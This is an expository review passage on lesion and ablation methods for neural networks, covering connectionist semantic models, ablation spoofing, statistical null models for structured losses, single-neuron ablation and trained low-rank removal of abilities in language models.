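The table shows which category the damage affected more. The numbers are 95 per cent confidence intervals for the area between the two accuracy curves, and positive values mean that the network stayed more accurate on artefacts. Each kind of damage has its own scale, so sizes can be compared only within a row.

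| Damage | Software training set | Template training set |
|---|---|---|
| Severing | no clear difference (−0.001 to +0.007) | artefacts worse (−0.022 to −0.016) |
| Weight noise | animals worse (+0.068 to +0.079) | animals worse (+0.014 to +0.026) |
| Removing neurons | animals slightly worse (+0.001 to +0.014) | artefacts worse (−0.019 to −0.006) |
| Scaling | animals worse (+0.007 to +0.014) | artefacts worse (−0.017 to −0.011) |

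The replication succeeded with the software set but failed with the template set, because severing connections then harmed performance on artefacts more than on animals. Neither disease produces this pattern, but some stroke patients show it, so a modeller who had used only the template set might have presented the network as an explanation of those patients' deficits instead.

To check that the results from the template set were not a fluke, Guest and colleagues generated 19 more sets from the same template. Across all 20, severing connections still tended to harm artefacts more than animals, while noise still tended to harm animals more. The results for removing neurons and for scaling were too variable to show a clear direction.

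The results also count against the dimming explanation. Between 43 and 54 per cent of the weights in each part of the network were positive, so severing connections removed inhibition about as often as excitation and could not just dim the activity. Scaling is much closer to dimming, but it affected the two categories unequally with both training sets.

The two sets gave different results because animals had more features in the software set (about 42 each) than in the template set (36), while artefacts had nearly the same number in both. When Guest and colleagues gave the animals in a template-based set more features, the network behaved as it had with the software set. They conclude that having many features and being easily confused have opposite effects on how well knowledge survives severing. These effects happened to cancel out in the software set, so the equal losses there don't mean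 that the network stored animals and artefacts in the same way.

### A network for making tea and coffee

Guest and colleagues' second case study used a network by Botvinick and Plaut that chooses one action after another to make tea or coffee. It keeps track of its place in the task by feeding the activations of its hidden neurons back in at the next step. Guest and colleagues trained 12 copies and damaged them in five ways, using the four methods from the first study and also adding noise to the activations.

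Four of the five methods had equivalent effects: adding noise to the activations, adding noise to the weights, severing connections and removing neurons. With each of them, errors clustered at the boundaries between subtasks, such as after adding sugar. Mild damage made the network skip or insert whole subtasks, and severe damage disrupted the actions within them. The network mostly left subtasks out when making coffee, and mostly inserted subtasks that didn't belong when making tea.

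Unlike the other four methods, scaling caused no errors until the weights fell below 0.88 of their original strength for coffee or 0.49 for tea, and after that it caused only omissions. This is probably because the other methods randomly disturb the network's record of its place in the task, so that it responds to one situation as if it were a similar one, while scaling keeps the weights in proportion.

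Here too the errors reflected the training data. The network had learned only two long tasks, and the main difference between them was that coffee included cream. It left out the cream when it drifted from coffee into tea, and added cream when it drifted the other way. Guest and colleagues expect that a network trained on many more tasks would mostly make insertion errors, because more tasks could intrude.

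Earlier studies had also found that different kinds of damage had much the same effect. Plaut and Shallice found this when they compared three kinds of damage in a model of reading, and Bullinaria and Chater found it with five kinds in networks that learned rules and exceptions. Guest and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the training data. Different kinds of damage can affect categories differently if some categories have more features than others, or features that overlap more. Otherwise, the kind of damage may not matter.

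A researcher looking for structured degradation therefore has to rule out the number of features per item as a cause, along with difficulty and frequency. Even if a network loses animals in every repetition, the reason may be that animals have longer descriptions. To identify the cause, the researcher would have to vary the training set, the architecture and the kind of damage separately. That is easy in a network with a few hundred neurons, but few people can afford to retrain a large language model on altered data.

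### When the damage itself causes the failure

Every kind of ablation deprives later layers of information, but it also gives them patterns of activity that never occurred in training. These layers may then fail because the input is unfamiliar, even if they didn't need the missing information.

Replacing the output of one part of a network removes the information that output carried. The replacement can also mislead later layers, by making one input look like another or by contradicting what the rest of the network indicates. Only the first effect, which Li and Janson (2024) call "deletion" in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, shows what the part contributed. They call the second effect "spoofing".

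One way to separate the harm of deleting information from the harm of spoofing, in which the replacement value gives the rest of the network misleading information, is to find the constant that does the least harm when it replaces a part's activation. A constant carries no information about the particular input, so it deletes as much as zero does, and any extra harm from zero must be spoofing. A test on GPT-2-small, an early language model, used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median attention head or MLP block, the best constant did only 11.1 per cent as much harm as zero, so by this measure almost nine tenths of the apparent effect of zeroing was spoofing. The best constant did 33.0 per cent as much harm as the mean and 17.7 per cent as much as a resampled value.

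This result comes from one narrow task in one small model, so the share could be very different elsewhere. The best constant also shares a weakness with the mean. If every test item were a bird, the constant itself could push the network towards "bird" and hide the part's role in recognising birds.

One possible reply is to retrain the damaged network. *BASED-XAI* (2022) quotes Hooker and colleagues on a similar problem with removing features from a model's input. They argue that without retraining, it is unclear whether performance fell because the features were informative or because the input had become unfamiliar. But retraining produces a different network, so it can't show what the original network relied on. In Jarvis and colleagues' experiment, retraining also changed which knowledge was lost.

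Many researchers replace a part's output with its mean instead of zero. Li and Subramani point out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a model, and they reran their main experiments with means. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives a reason why zero can do more harm. All parts share the residual stream, so zeroing a part that is irrelevant to a task can still disrupt later parts that matter. In that paper's experiments, a model cut down to the parts needed for one task had to keep more parts with zeros than with means.

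Milder damage, such as a little noise, should keep the activations closer to normal, though strong noise need not.

A result is also more convincing if different methods agree on it, provided the methods really differ. Roll and colleagues' check with averages is weaker evidence if the weights averaged close to zero, as they often do in trained networks, because the two lesions are then nearly the same. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) compares noise with removing weights from the computation and with setting them to zero. The last two methods should give identical outputs, so agreement between them would not be evidence that a result holds for other kinds of damage.

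*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range. Whether this invalidates a result depends on how the rest of the network responds to those activations. Roll and colleagues cautiously treat their loss profiles as the results of a stress test, not as a description of what each part normally does.

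### Repeating the experiment on a degraded network

Dmitry Vaintrob proposes another check in two online posts, *Dmitry’s Koan* and *Why you should try degrading NN behavior in experiments*. When researchers alter a network to find or produce some behaviour, they nearly always make it perform worse. They may have found a real mechanism, or pieced together fragments of several that only look like one. These two cases are hard to tell apart because networks have so many weights and their neurons serve so many purposes.

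Vaintrob suggests repeating the experiment on versions of the network that are already somewhat worse in a "natural" way. These versions should have kept some of the original's mechanisms and gained few new ones. Ideally, at some level of degradation, the intervention will still have its effect but no longer make performance significantly worse. The effect is then less likely to be an artefact of a clumsy intervention.

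His preferred way to degrade a network is Langevin sampling. Starting from the trained weights, the procedure combines steps that reduce the error with random noise:

w ← w − η∇L(w) + noise,

where L is the error, ∇L(w) is the direction in which it rises fastest, and η is the step size. The aim is to reach a random set of weights that is still near the original but has a chosen, higher error. The noise disrupts everything, while the error-reducing steps mainly repair what matters most for performance. Vaintrob expects broadly useful mechanisms to survive and memorised details to disappear. Saved copies from earlier in training are another option, but he thinks they may be a poor one, because networks often learn less general behaviour before they learn to generalise.

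The idea must be adapted for lesion studies, where a drop in performance is the result being studied rather than a side effect. In the bird example, the test would be whether the lesion still makes a degraded network fail on birds but no longer harms anything else. Rare concepts would be hard to test this way because they contribute little to overall performance, so the degradation might remove them before the lesion does.

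Vaintrob calls the proposal "a very small, idealized sketch", and neither post reports an experiment that tries it. He also says overall error may not be the best measure of how far to degrade a network.

### Matching the damage to the question

| Question | Damage to use | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| How much wiring can the network lose? | Sever random connections | Repeat with many masks and several trained networks |
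| Can other neurons cover for missing ones? | Remove random neurons | Measure the losses before any retraining |
| How does knowledge fade as damage builds up? | Add noise to the weights | Check how many weights change sign |
| Is a weaker signal enough to cause the loss? | Scale all the weights | Use small steps, because errors may start suddenly |
| Do the errors vary from one attempt to the next? | Add noise to the activations | Test each item many times |
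| What information does one part supply? | Replace its activation with the mean or the best constant | Include every category in the reference set |
| What will compression remove? | Use the actual pruning or quantization method | Don't assume that random damage gives the same result |

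## Measuring the losses and comparing them with chance

After choosing a kind of damage, a researcher applies it many times and records the results in a matrix with one row per lesion and one column per test item. Each entry is how much that lesion worsened the network's performance on that item, so each row is one lesion's loss profile. The researcher needs many rows to show that the network tends to fail on birds as a group, because a single row can only show that it did so after one lesion.

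The following example uses invented numbers. Each entry is the drop, in percentage points, in a network's accuracy at naming photographs of the object.

| Lesion | Robin | Owl | Hammer | Saw | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| C | 45 | 55 | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| Average | 32 | 42 | 32 | 42 | 37 |

Some of this variation has nothing to do with categories. Lesion C did more damage overall, and under every lesion the owl lost 10 points more than the robin, and the saw 10 more than the hammer. If only severity and the fragility of single items mattered, each entry would be

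expected loss = lesion average + item average − overall average.

For the robin under lesion A, that gives 25 points, but the robin lost 40. Subtracting the expected loss from every entry leaves +15 for both birds and −15 for both tools under lesion A, the opposite under lesion B, and zero under lesion C. Of the total variance in the matrix, severity explains 34 per cent, item fragility 9 per cent and category the remaining 57 per cent. Real matrices also contain noise, so category would explain only part of what is left over. (Lesions A and B also form a double dissociation, but a later section explains how these can arise by chance.)

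Categories are coarse because they treat a robin and an ostrich as equally close to a sparrow. To test similarity instead, the researcher calculates how strongly the leftover losses of each pair of items correlate across lesions. If relations between concepts govern the losses, the correlation should be higher for pairs that share more features. In the earlier table of four living things, for example, it should be higher for canary and salmon than for canary and oak.

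### Making the entries comparable

A network that knows nothing still gets about half of all yes/no questions right. Suppose damage lowers a model's score from 90 to 70 per cent on a yes/no test and also on a test with written answers, where guessing earns nothing. Both scores fall by 20 points, but the yes/no score was only 40 points above guessing, so the model has lost half of what it could lose. On the written test it has lost 22 per cent. Wang and Bagci therefore use

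corrected score = (damaged score − chance) / (intact score − chance),

which is 1 for the intact model and 0 for guessing. This correction can reverse a result. They cite a study by Du and colleagues in which longer inputs cost the model Mistral-7B 34.2 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and 20.3 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. After correction, GSM8K had lost 48 per cent and MMLU 70 per cent.

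How a researcher collects the answers can matter even more. In a preprint, Badkur and Dak describe adding Gaussian noise to the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion weights. At a noise level of 0.2, the model kept 82.2 per cent of its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, but only 45.1 per cent of its score on GSM8K (p = 0.033).

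The scoring method largely explains why different components at first seemed to support different kinds of ability when they added noise to single components. With noise of 2.0 in the attention part of layer 29, the model kept 47.4 per cent on MMLU when they used log-likelihood, which compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers. With the same questions and the same damage, the figure was 4.4 per cent when the model had to write its answer, and in 93.1 per cent of cases the scoring procedure could not extract an answer from the text.

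Even the 47.4 per cent may overstate what the model still knew. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25 per cent right. If the intact model scored 68 per cent, for example, a damaged model that only guessed would keep 37 per cent of that score. With the same intact score, the corrected score for the 47.4 per cent result would be about 0.17.

The scoring control doesn't explain the gap between IFEval and GSM8K, because both tests require written answers. But a mathematics problem takes several steps, and a mistake in any of them can make the answer wrong, so noise could lower the GSM8K score more even if the two abilities used the same parts of the model. The p-value is also weaker evidence if Badkur and Dak picked this pair after seeing the results. They tested four families of abilities, which make six pairs. If each pair independently had a 3.3 per cent chance of such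 a gap, the chance of finding at least one would be 18 per cent.

### How often chance produces a clean loss

Take eight items, four birds and four tools, and a lesion that removes four of them. There are 70 ways to choose four items from eight, and only two of them take a whole category and leave the other untouched. If every choice is equally likely, the chance of such a clean loss is 2/70, or about 2.9 per cent. That is below the usual threshold of 5 per cent, so a researcher who ran one lesion might report it as evidence of structure. Over 20 independent lesions, however, the chance of at least one clean loss is

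1 − (68/70)²⁰ ≈ 0.44, or 44 per cent.

Three clean losses among the 20 would be much better evidence, because that many would occur by chance only 1.8 per cent of the time.

These figures rest on a null model, a description of what the losses would look like without the supposed structure. Here the null model is that every item is equally at risk, which is often wrong. Suppose the birds were harder from the start, so that as the lesion removes items one at a time, each remaining bird is three times as likely to go next as each remaining tool. The chance that the first four items lost are all birds is then 12/16 × 9/13 × 6/10 × 3/7, or 13.4 per cent. The next table gives the chance of a clean loss of either category.

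| Risk to a bird compared with a tool | In one lesion | At least once in 20 | At least three times in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.9% | 44% | 1.8% |
| Twice as high | 6.9% | 76% | 15% |
| Three times as high | 13.4% | 94% | 51% |

If the birds are at triple risk, three clean losses in 20 lesions are more likely than not, even in a network that doesn't group birds together. But nearly all of those losses would be of birds, because clean losses of tools would be 243 times rarer. Clean losses of both categories would be much harder to attribute to difficulty.

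Researchers usually don't know the true probabilities, so they estimate them by shuffling the data. In a permutation test, they leave the losses as they are, reassign the category labels to the columns at random and recalculate how much variance category explains. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffled labellings explain at least as much variance as the real one, the match between losses and categories is unlikely to be an accident. Each column must keep its new label in every row, because an item that fails under one lesion often fails under the next, and shuffling each row separately would wrongly treat those failures as independent.

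There are only 35 ways to divide eight items into two groups of four, so the p-value of this test can never be lower than 1/35, or 2.9 per cent, no matter how often the researcher repeats the damage. Using more items lowers this limit, since there are 6,435 ways to divide sixteen items into two groups of eight.

### Matching difficulty, frequency and severity

An ordinary permutation test assumes that all items are equally likely to be lost. To allow for difficulty, the researcher can swap category labels only between items of similar difficulty. If every bird is harder than every tool, no swaps are possible, and the researcher can't separate the effect of category from the effect of difficulty.

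Accuracy before the damage can miss large differences in difficulty between tasks. Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025), in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, trained small networks to tell apart either an easy pair of handwritten digits, 0 and 7, or a hard pair, 7 and 9. They chose the pairs by measuring how alike the images were. Without retraining the networks, they pruned the weakest connections, added noise or replaced every weight with its sign, +1 or −1. The networks trained on the hard pair lost accuracy sooner under pruning and noise. Keeping only the signs reduced them to roughly chance, while the networks trained on the easy pair stayed fairly accurate.

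Before the damage, the networks scored above 98 per cent on every pair of digits. Someone who matched the pairs on accuracy would have considered them equally difficult and might have mistaken the difference after damage for a sign of how the networks organise digits. The pattern was similar for pictures of clothing, and the curves for both data sets summarise 100 trained networks per task. However, each network learned only one distinction, so the experiment doesn't show which of several distinctions a single network would lose first.

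It also points to a problem with matching. Sevens and nines are hard to tell apart because they look alike, and a theory of structured losses bases its predictions on similarity. Matching items on everything that makes them easy to confuse may therefore remove the structure along with the difficulty. One way to avoid this is to match items on how alike their images are, then test whether closeness in meaning predicts anything more. Jankowski and colleagues also propose using the accuracy lost after such damage as a general measure of difficulty. That measure can't serve as a control here, because it would explain one loss by another.

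For language models, the answer margin, which is the intact model's preference for the right answer over the best wrong one, is a better control than accuracy. When Wang and Bagci removed the effect of the margin, the agreement between models fell from 0.946 to 0.678. When they removed the effect of intact accuracy instead, it was still 0.921. Controlling for accuracy alone would have left most of the shared order of losses unexplained, and it might then have been attributed to the models' concepts.

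Frequency is just as easy to measure in the wrong way. For questions about capital cities, a researcher could count how often the country appears in a large collection of text, or how often the capital does. Wang and Bagci found that the capital's frequency predicted which answers survived when they held the country's frequency constant, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.70. When they held the capital's frequency constant instead, the correlations for the country's frequency were between −0.22 and 0.18. They think this explains why an earlier study found that compression spared knowledge of obscure things, since the study had grouped facts by the popularity of the thing asked about. Their counts come from a public collection of text, because the models' training data are not public.

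The severity of damage also needs to be matched, because a difference between two kinds of damage may only mean that one was stronger. Like Roll and colleagues, Wang and Bagci matched damage by its effects. For each model, they adjusted noise, zeroing and neuron removal separately, aiming for the same eight levels of overall performance, from 0.95 of the intact score down to 0.08. They set these levels on calibration items before running the main tests. The number of altered weights would be a poor measure of severity, because altering more weights can improve performance. When Jankowski and colleagues reduced the weights of the hard-pair networks to their signs and then pruned them, accuracy stayed near chance at first but recovered sharply as more connections were removed.

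A stricter null model holds both lesion severity and item fragility constant. It uses a matrix that records whether each item was lost or survived under each lesion. Where one lesion removed the robin but not the hammer, and another removed the hammer but not the robin, the shuffle swaps the outcomes. Each swap preserves the number of items each lesion removed and the number of lesions that removed each item. After many swaps, the matrix is otherwise random. If birds fail together more often in the real matrix than in nearly all the shuffled ones, neither severity nor fragility can explain it. The test is conservative because it also discards any structure that makes a whole category more fragile under every lesion.

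### Fitting a few patterns to the whole matrix

The tests above need a category or a measure of similarity that the researcher has chosen in advance. A low-rank fit looks for patterns without one. It approximates the matrix in the same way that the deep linear network's table breaks down into modes:

losses ≈ a₁b₁ᵀ + a₂b₂ᵀ + …

Each a lists how strongly each lesion shows a pattern, and the matching b lists how much each item takes part in that pattern. With one pattern, the lesions differ only in strength, and the items are vulnerable in the same order under every lesion. If some lesions cause losses mainly for birds and others mainly for tools, another pattern is needed to fit the data.

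Wang and Bagci fitted a single pattern, in the form

corrected score ≈ exp(−n × h),

where h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of a task in a given answer format. Taking logarithms turns this into a matrix of rank one, because each entry is −n × h. For each model and each kind of damage separately, the fit explained 87 to 95 per cent of the variance for noise, zeroing and neuron removal, and 74 to 88 per cent for layer removal. One fit for all seven kinds of damage to a model, including compression, still explained 72 to 82 per cent.

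Most of the losses therefore look like the effect of overall damage severity on tasks that differ in fragility, and separate groups of abilities aren't needed to explain them. But this experiment was unlikely to find such groups, because the random damage affected the whole network and the researchers averaged the scores over several random draws before fitting. If one draw had harmed science questions and another arithmetic, averaging would have hidden most of the difference.

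Adding patterns to a model always improves its fit to the data it was fitted to, even if the patterns capture only noise. The usual remedy is to hide some entries, fit the model to the rest and see how well it predicts the hidden ones. If adding category to a model that already contains difficulty, frequency and severity doesn't improve these predictions, category isn't helping to explain the losses. Hiding scattered entries is a fairly easy test, though, because the model can estimate a lesion's severity from the other entries in the same row.

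Predicting the effects of an unfamiliar kind of damage is harder. Wang and Bagci estimated the effects of task and answer format from three of four kinds of random damage, then used those estimates to predict fragility under the fourth. The median correlation between predicted and measured fragility was 0.851, compared with 0.597 using task alone and 0.512 using format alone.

They also tested the shared order by shuffling the task labels. They left out the three most robust tasks and the most fragile one, which could have inflated the agreement. The correlation between kinds of damage was 0.727, while 95 per cent of the shuffled results were below 0.184. This is strong evidence that the order recurs, but it can't show why. Testing for structure requires shuffling the categories the tasks belong to.

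### Changing the data slightly instead of breaking the network

The same kind of analysis works on a matrix that comes from very small disturbances. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, ask how each part of a network would respond if its training data shifted slightly, for example towards computer code or legal text. They write the shifted data as a mixture,

q_h = (1 − h)q + hq′,

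where q is the original data, q′ is the new kind of text and h is its share. The susceptibility of a part, such as an attention head, is its rate of response as h starts to rise from zero:

χ = (1/nβ) × d⟨φ⟩/dh, at h = 0.

Here φ is the extra error from varying the weights of that part while the other weights stay fixed. The brackets denote an average over many slightly altered versions of the trained network, with versions that make fewer errors counting for more. The constants n and β determine how strongly the average favours those versions.

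This would be expensive to measure if it meant retraining the network on each mixture. Baker and colleagues show that it equals

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL),

where ΔL is the error on the shifted data minus the error on the original data. The covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is therefore enough to sample altered weights near the trained ones, using a form of the Langevin sampling described in the previous section, and record both quantities each time.

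They can do the same for a single token in its context. After they subtract each head's average, a negative value means that changes to the head that make the token less likely also tend to raise the network's overall error, so the head probably helps to predict that token. A positive value suggests that the head hinders that prediction.

Baker and colleagues applied this to a language model with three million weights and two layers of eight attention heads each. They took 20,000 tokens from each of several data sets and made a matrix for each layer, with one row per token and one column per head. Then they broke each matrix into patterns, ordered by the variance each explained. The leading pattern explained 95.34 per cent of the variance in the lower layer and 99.14 per cent in the upper one. This pattern was nearly the same for all heads and mostly distinguished tokens that start a word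 from tokens that end one.

The next pattern explained only 1.83 and 0.39 per cent, but it separated the heads of the induction circuit from the rest. These heads work together to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. If the text contains "Prior Art", for example, the model predicts "Art" the next time "Prior" appears. Earlier research had identified the same heads by other means, and the pattern appeared in all four networks that Baker and colleagues trained from different random starting points.

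The share of variance a pattern explains is therefore a poor guide to whether it matters. A researcher who kept only the leading pattern would have missed the circuit, but most of the small patterns were noise. The circuit's pattern is credible because it was consistent across four networks and agreed with earlier work. The bracket-matching pattern that followed it was less clear.

When Baker and colleagues ablated the heads, the resulting losses were almost uncorrelated with the susceptibilities, so susceptibilities are not just a gentler version of ablation. They avoid the strange activations that a large lesion can cause, but they depend on the quality of the sampling, and the effect of the sampling settings is still poorly understood. The patterns in this small model concern words, repetition and brackets, and no one has yet tested whether the method would separate concepts such as bird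 and fish.

### Losses that recur and errors that vary

When Wang and Bagci applied the same kind of random damage twice at the same strength, accuracy on a given task and format differed by a median of almost 12 percentage points. In a similar experiment, a 10-point gap in accuracy between birds and tools after one lesion would mean little.

Some abilities vary much more than others across random draws of the noise. Badkur and Dak measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. It was 67.6 per cent for the model's refusals of unsafe requests and below 13 per cent for its other abilities. To estimate the average with a standard error of 10 per cent of its value, a researcher would need about 46 draws for the refusals but only two for the other abilities. With only a few draws, refusals could easily look more robust or more fragile than they are.

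Statisticians separate what recurs from what varies by splitting the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the systematic error, the distance between the average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how much single answers scatter around their average. In a lesion study, the average would be over many random lesions of the same kind.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this split to ask whether AI models fail consistently or erratically. They usually sampled at least 30 answers to each question from the same undamaged model, and defined error-incoherence as the variance divided by the total error. At 0 the errors are always the same, and at 1 they are entirely inconsistent.

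This measures how consistent the errors are, but not whether they follow relations between concepts. If damaged networks never named a picture of a robin correctly, the squared-error version of the formula would give them the following scores.

| Answers for the robin | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "sparrow" | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "spanner" | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| "Sparrow" or "finch", equally often | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
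| "Spanner" or "lorry", equally often | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A network that repeatedly confuses the robin with other birds has probably retained some knowledge of what birds have in common, but it gets the same score as one that confuses the robin with tools and vehicles. It even looks less consistent than a network that always answers "spanner". To detect the difference, a researcher has to compare the wrong answers with the right one, for example by counting how many belong to the same category as the right answer, then repeating the count with shuffled categories to see how many would match by chance.

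Inconsistent errors may also reflect the difficulty of the questions more than the way a network stores concepts. Hägele and colleagues found that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer, and harder questions tended to lead to longer reasoning. Even among attempts at the same question, the longer half had more variable errors but similar accuracy. If damaged models behave similarly, a lesion could produce scattered answers to hard questions and consistent answers to easy ones even when the model represents both kinds of knowledge in the same way.

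## Removing single neurons, directions and concepts

To test whether a concept depends on its own part of a network, researchers can remove one small part and check whether this impairs only that concept. They first tried this with single neurons in image classifiers. In language models, they have also removed directions, which are fixed patterns of activity across many neurons, and have used training to change the weights so that the model loses one ability or concept.

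### Neurons with a preferred class

Some neurons in an image classifier respond much more to one class of picture than to the others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured this preference as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation for its preferred class and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. (In networks for photographs, a "neuron" here means one detector that the network applies at every position in the picture.)

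Morcos and colleagues then silenced neurons one at a time and measured how much the error on test pictures rose. In a network for handwritten digits, a neuron's selectivity hardly predicted this rise (correlation 0.095). In networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. Most of that effect came from the early layers. They warned that studying highly selective neurons might be a misleading way to understand a network, though they measured selectivity only for whole classes, not for features such as fur or wheels.

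In one study of CIFAR-10 networks, researchers silenced neurons by setting their activations to zero, because replacing them with their average did more damage. Li and Janson found that zeroing did more damage in GPT-2-small. The results probably differ because the image classifiers used ReLU neurons, which are often inactive, so zero is a normal value for them.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured how removing single neurons affected accuracy on each class. In a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place, removing a neuron that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a neuron that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the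 neurons in the last convolutional layer, removing the neuron lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points. Bau and colleagues reported the same pattern in 2020.

These findings are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues because overall accuracy is an average over all classes. If removing a neuron lowers accuracy by 50 points on one of 365 classes and harms no others, overall accuracy falls by only 0.14 points. If removing another neuron lowers accuracy by half a point on every class, overall accuracy falls by 0.5 points, though the loss is barely noticeable in any one class. Ranking neurons by overall harm therefore favours neurons that help slightly with every class. Zhou and colleagues found that removing the more selective neurons in their own network did less harm overall but more harm to the class most affected.

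Averaging is a weaker explanation for the networks with ten classes, where a 50-point loss in one class would lower overall accuracy by 5 points. Another explanation is redundancy. If several neurons respond to cats, the network can lose any one of them without much harm. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises this problem and cites work by Amjad and colleagues in which removing neurons cumulatively instead of one at a time suggested that selectivity does help. It also points out that ablation can show how a trained network uses its selective neurons, but not whether the network needed to learn them.

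The worst of 365 per-class losses will look large after almost any damage, so Zhou and colleagues compared removing single neurons with removing random directions, each a mixture of many neurons. Removing random directions did less harm to the worst-affected class, so single neurons therefore carried some class-specific information. Training with dropout on the same layer made the worst losses much smaller, because it spread the information across more neurons.

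The classes harmed by removing the same neuron often shared something visible, such as the beds in bedrooms and youth hostels. But one neuron responded to trade signs on a white background, and removing it mostly harmed recognition of ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. Someone who had grouped the classes by meaning would probably have called that loss random, although it reflected a feature that the network used.

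### Neurons that everything depends on

Removing a few neurons from a language model can severely damage all its abilities at once. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, added noise to a short text and ranked each model's neurons by how much their activations changed. They then set the top-ranked neurons to zero, one after another, and tracked the model's perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. In some of the 21 models they tested, removing three neurons was enough to cause a collapse. In Llama-3.3-70B, removing seven neurons raised the perplexity from 5.4 to about 3.9 million.

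Llama 3 models choose from about 128,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token equal probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. The damaged model's perplexity was 30 times higher, so it was confidently predicting the wrong tokens. Lost information alone would not have this effect. Removing the neurons had probably left later layers with misleading activity, a problem Li and Janson call spoofing.

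The collapse was also sudden. Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for the capital of France after removing one, two and then three critical neurons. "Paris" was still the model's first choice after the first two removals, with probabilities of 0.74 and 0.46. After the third, its probability fell to 0.000005, and 30,697 other tokens ranked higher.

A collapse like this reveals little about concepts, because the model loses the ability to handle birds and tools alike. The damage just before the collapse may be more informative. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) describes an earlier stage in models that process both pictures and text, when their output already contained garbled words but they still understood most of their input.

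Badly disturbed models often repeat the same words over and over, which is also a general failure. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports repetitive loops when researchers pushed two models too hard towards answering in another language, especially in the final layer. Even undamaged models can get stuck. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026), a small Gemma 4 model asked to list the constellations fell into a loop in seven of eight attempts. If a damaged model looped like this when asked to list birds, a tester could easily conclude that it had lost its knowledge of birds.

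### Training a change that removes one ability

To remove an ability without wrecking the model, researchers can train the damage itself. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, leave the original weights W fixed and add a trained change:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

The matrix A picks out r patterns in the input, and B determines what each one adds to the output. The rank of the change is r, and α scales the size of the change. A rank-2 change to a 2,048 by 2,048 weight matrix needs 8,192 numbers instead of about 4.2 million.

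For each question in the target task, training lowers

log p(right answer) − log p(wrong answer),

so that the model stops preferring "bonjour" to "bonsoir" as the French for "hello", for example. At the same time, a penalty discourages the change from having any effect on ordinary text. Two more penalties keep it small and concentrate it in few weights.

Fu and colleagues removed five abilities from Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, changing only the ten most important components each time. Before these changes, the model had a perplexity of 11.1 and an average score of 0.50 on 24 varied tasks.

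| Ability removed | Fall in accuracy (points) | Perplexity afterwards | Average score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 20 | 11.2 | 0.49 |
| Common sense | 21 | 11.2 | 0.47 |
| Working out who receives an object | 43 | 11.2 | 0.49 |
| Moral reasoning | 28 | 11.1 | 0.50 |
| Analogies | 20 | 11.1 | 0.48 |

Methods that first located important components and then added noise to them did much worse. One of them, causal tracing, lowered accuracy on the recipient task by 38 points but raised perplexity to 104 and cut the average score to 0.04. SCALPEL had an advantage in this comparison because it was the only method that trained its damage to spare other abilities. Each test set also had only 20 to 40 questions, so a fall of 20 points is a difference of four to eight answers.

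In a larger experiment, Fu and colleagues targeted 24 abilities one by one, and some were much harder to isolate. Removing common sense lowered the average score from 0.497 to 0.379, and removing language generation raised perplexity from 11.1 to 50.6. They think that abilities such as dialogue and text generation rely on parts of the network that many tasks share. However, they report only an average for the side effects, so it is unclear whether removing common sense harmed every other task a little or a few badly.

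The model may still be able to tell right arithmetic answers from wrong ones, although arithmetic seemed to be the ability removed most cleanly. Accuracy fell from 100 per cent to zero, while perplexity and the average score hardly changed. But if the test compares one right answer with one wrong answer, guessing would score about 50 per cent. A score of zero therefore suggests that the model still distinguishes the answers but now gives the wrong one a higher probability. (The scoring may differ between tasks, since the intact model scored as low as 12 per cent on one of them.) The training formula allows this reversal, because its value keeps falling after the wrong answer has become the more likely one. The same reversal appears in the recipient task, where the changed model gave a higher probability to Diego giving a gift to Diego than to Estelle.

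Fu and colleagues also compared ranks of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Rank 2 lowered accuracy by at least 20 points on all five tasks. Rank 1 worked better for moral reasoning and analogies but hardly affected common sense, and higher ranks were generally no better than rank 2. They conclude that abilities occupy low-dimensional subspaces, meaning a few directions are enough to capture them. But they add that the two-dimensional subspace is "not necessarily the unique or minimal" one.

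The ranks describe the change that disables an ability, and that change may be much simpler than the ability itself, just as deleting one line can stop a long program from running. A rank-8 change can do anything a rank-2 change can do, so when it works less well, the cause must be the training procedure. The rank applies to each weight matrix separately, so a rank-2 change to ten matrices can involve 20 dimensions in total.

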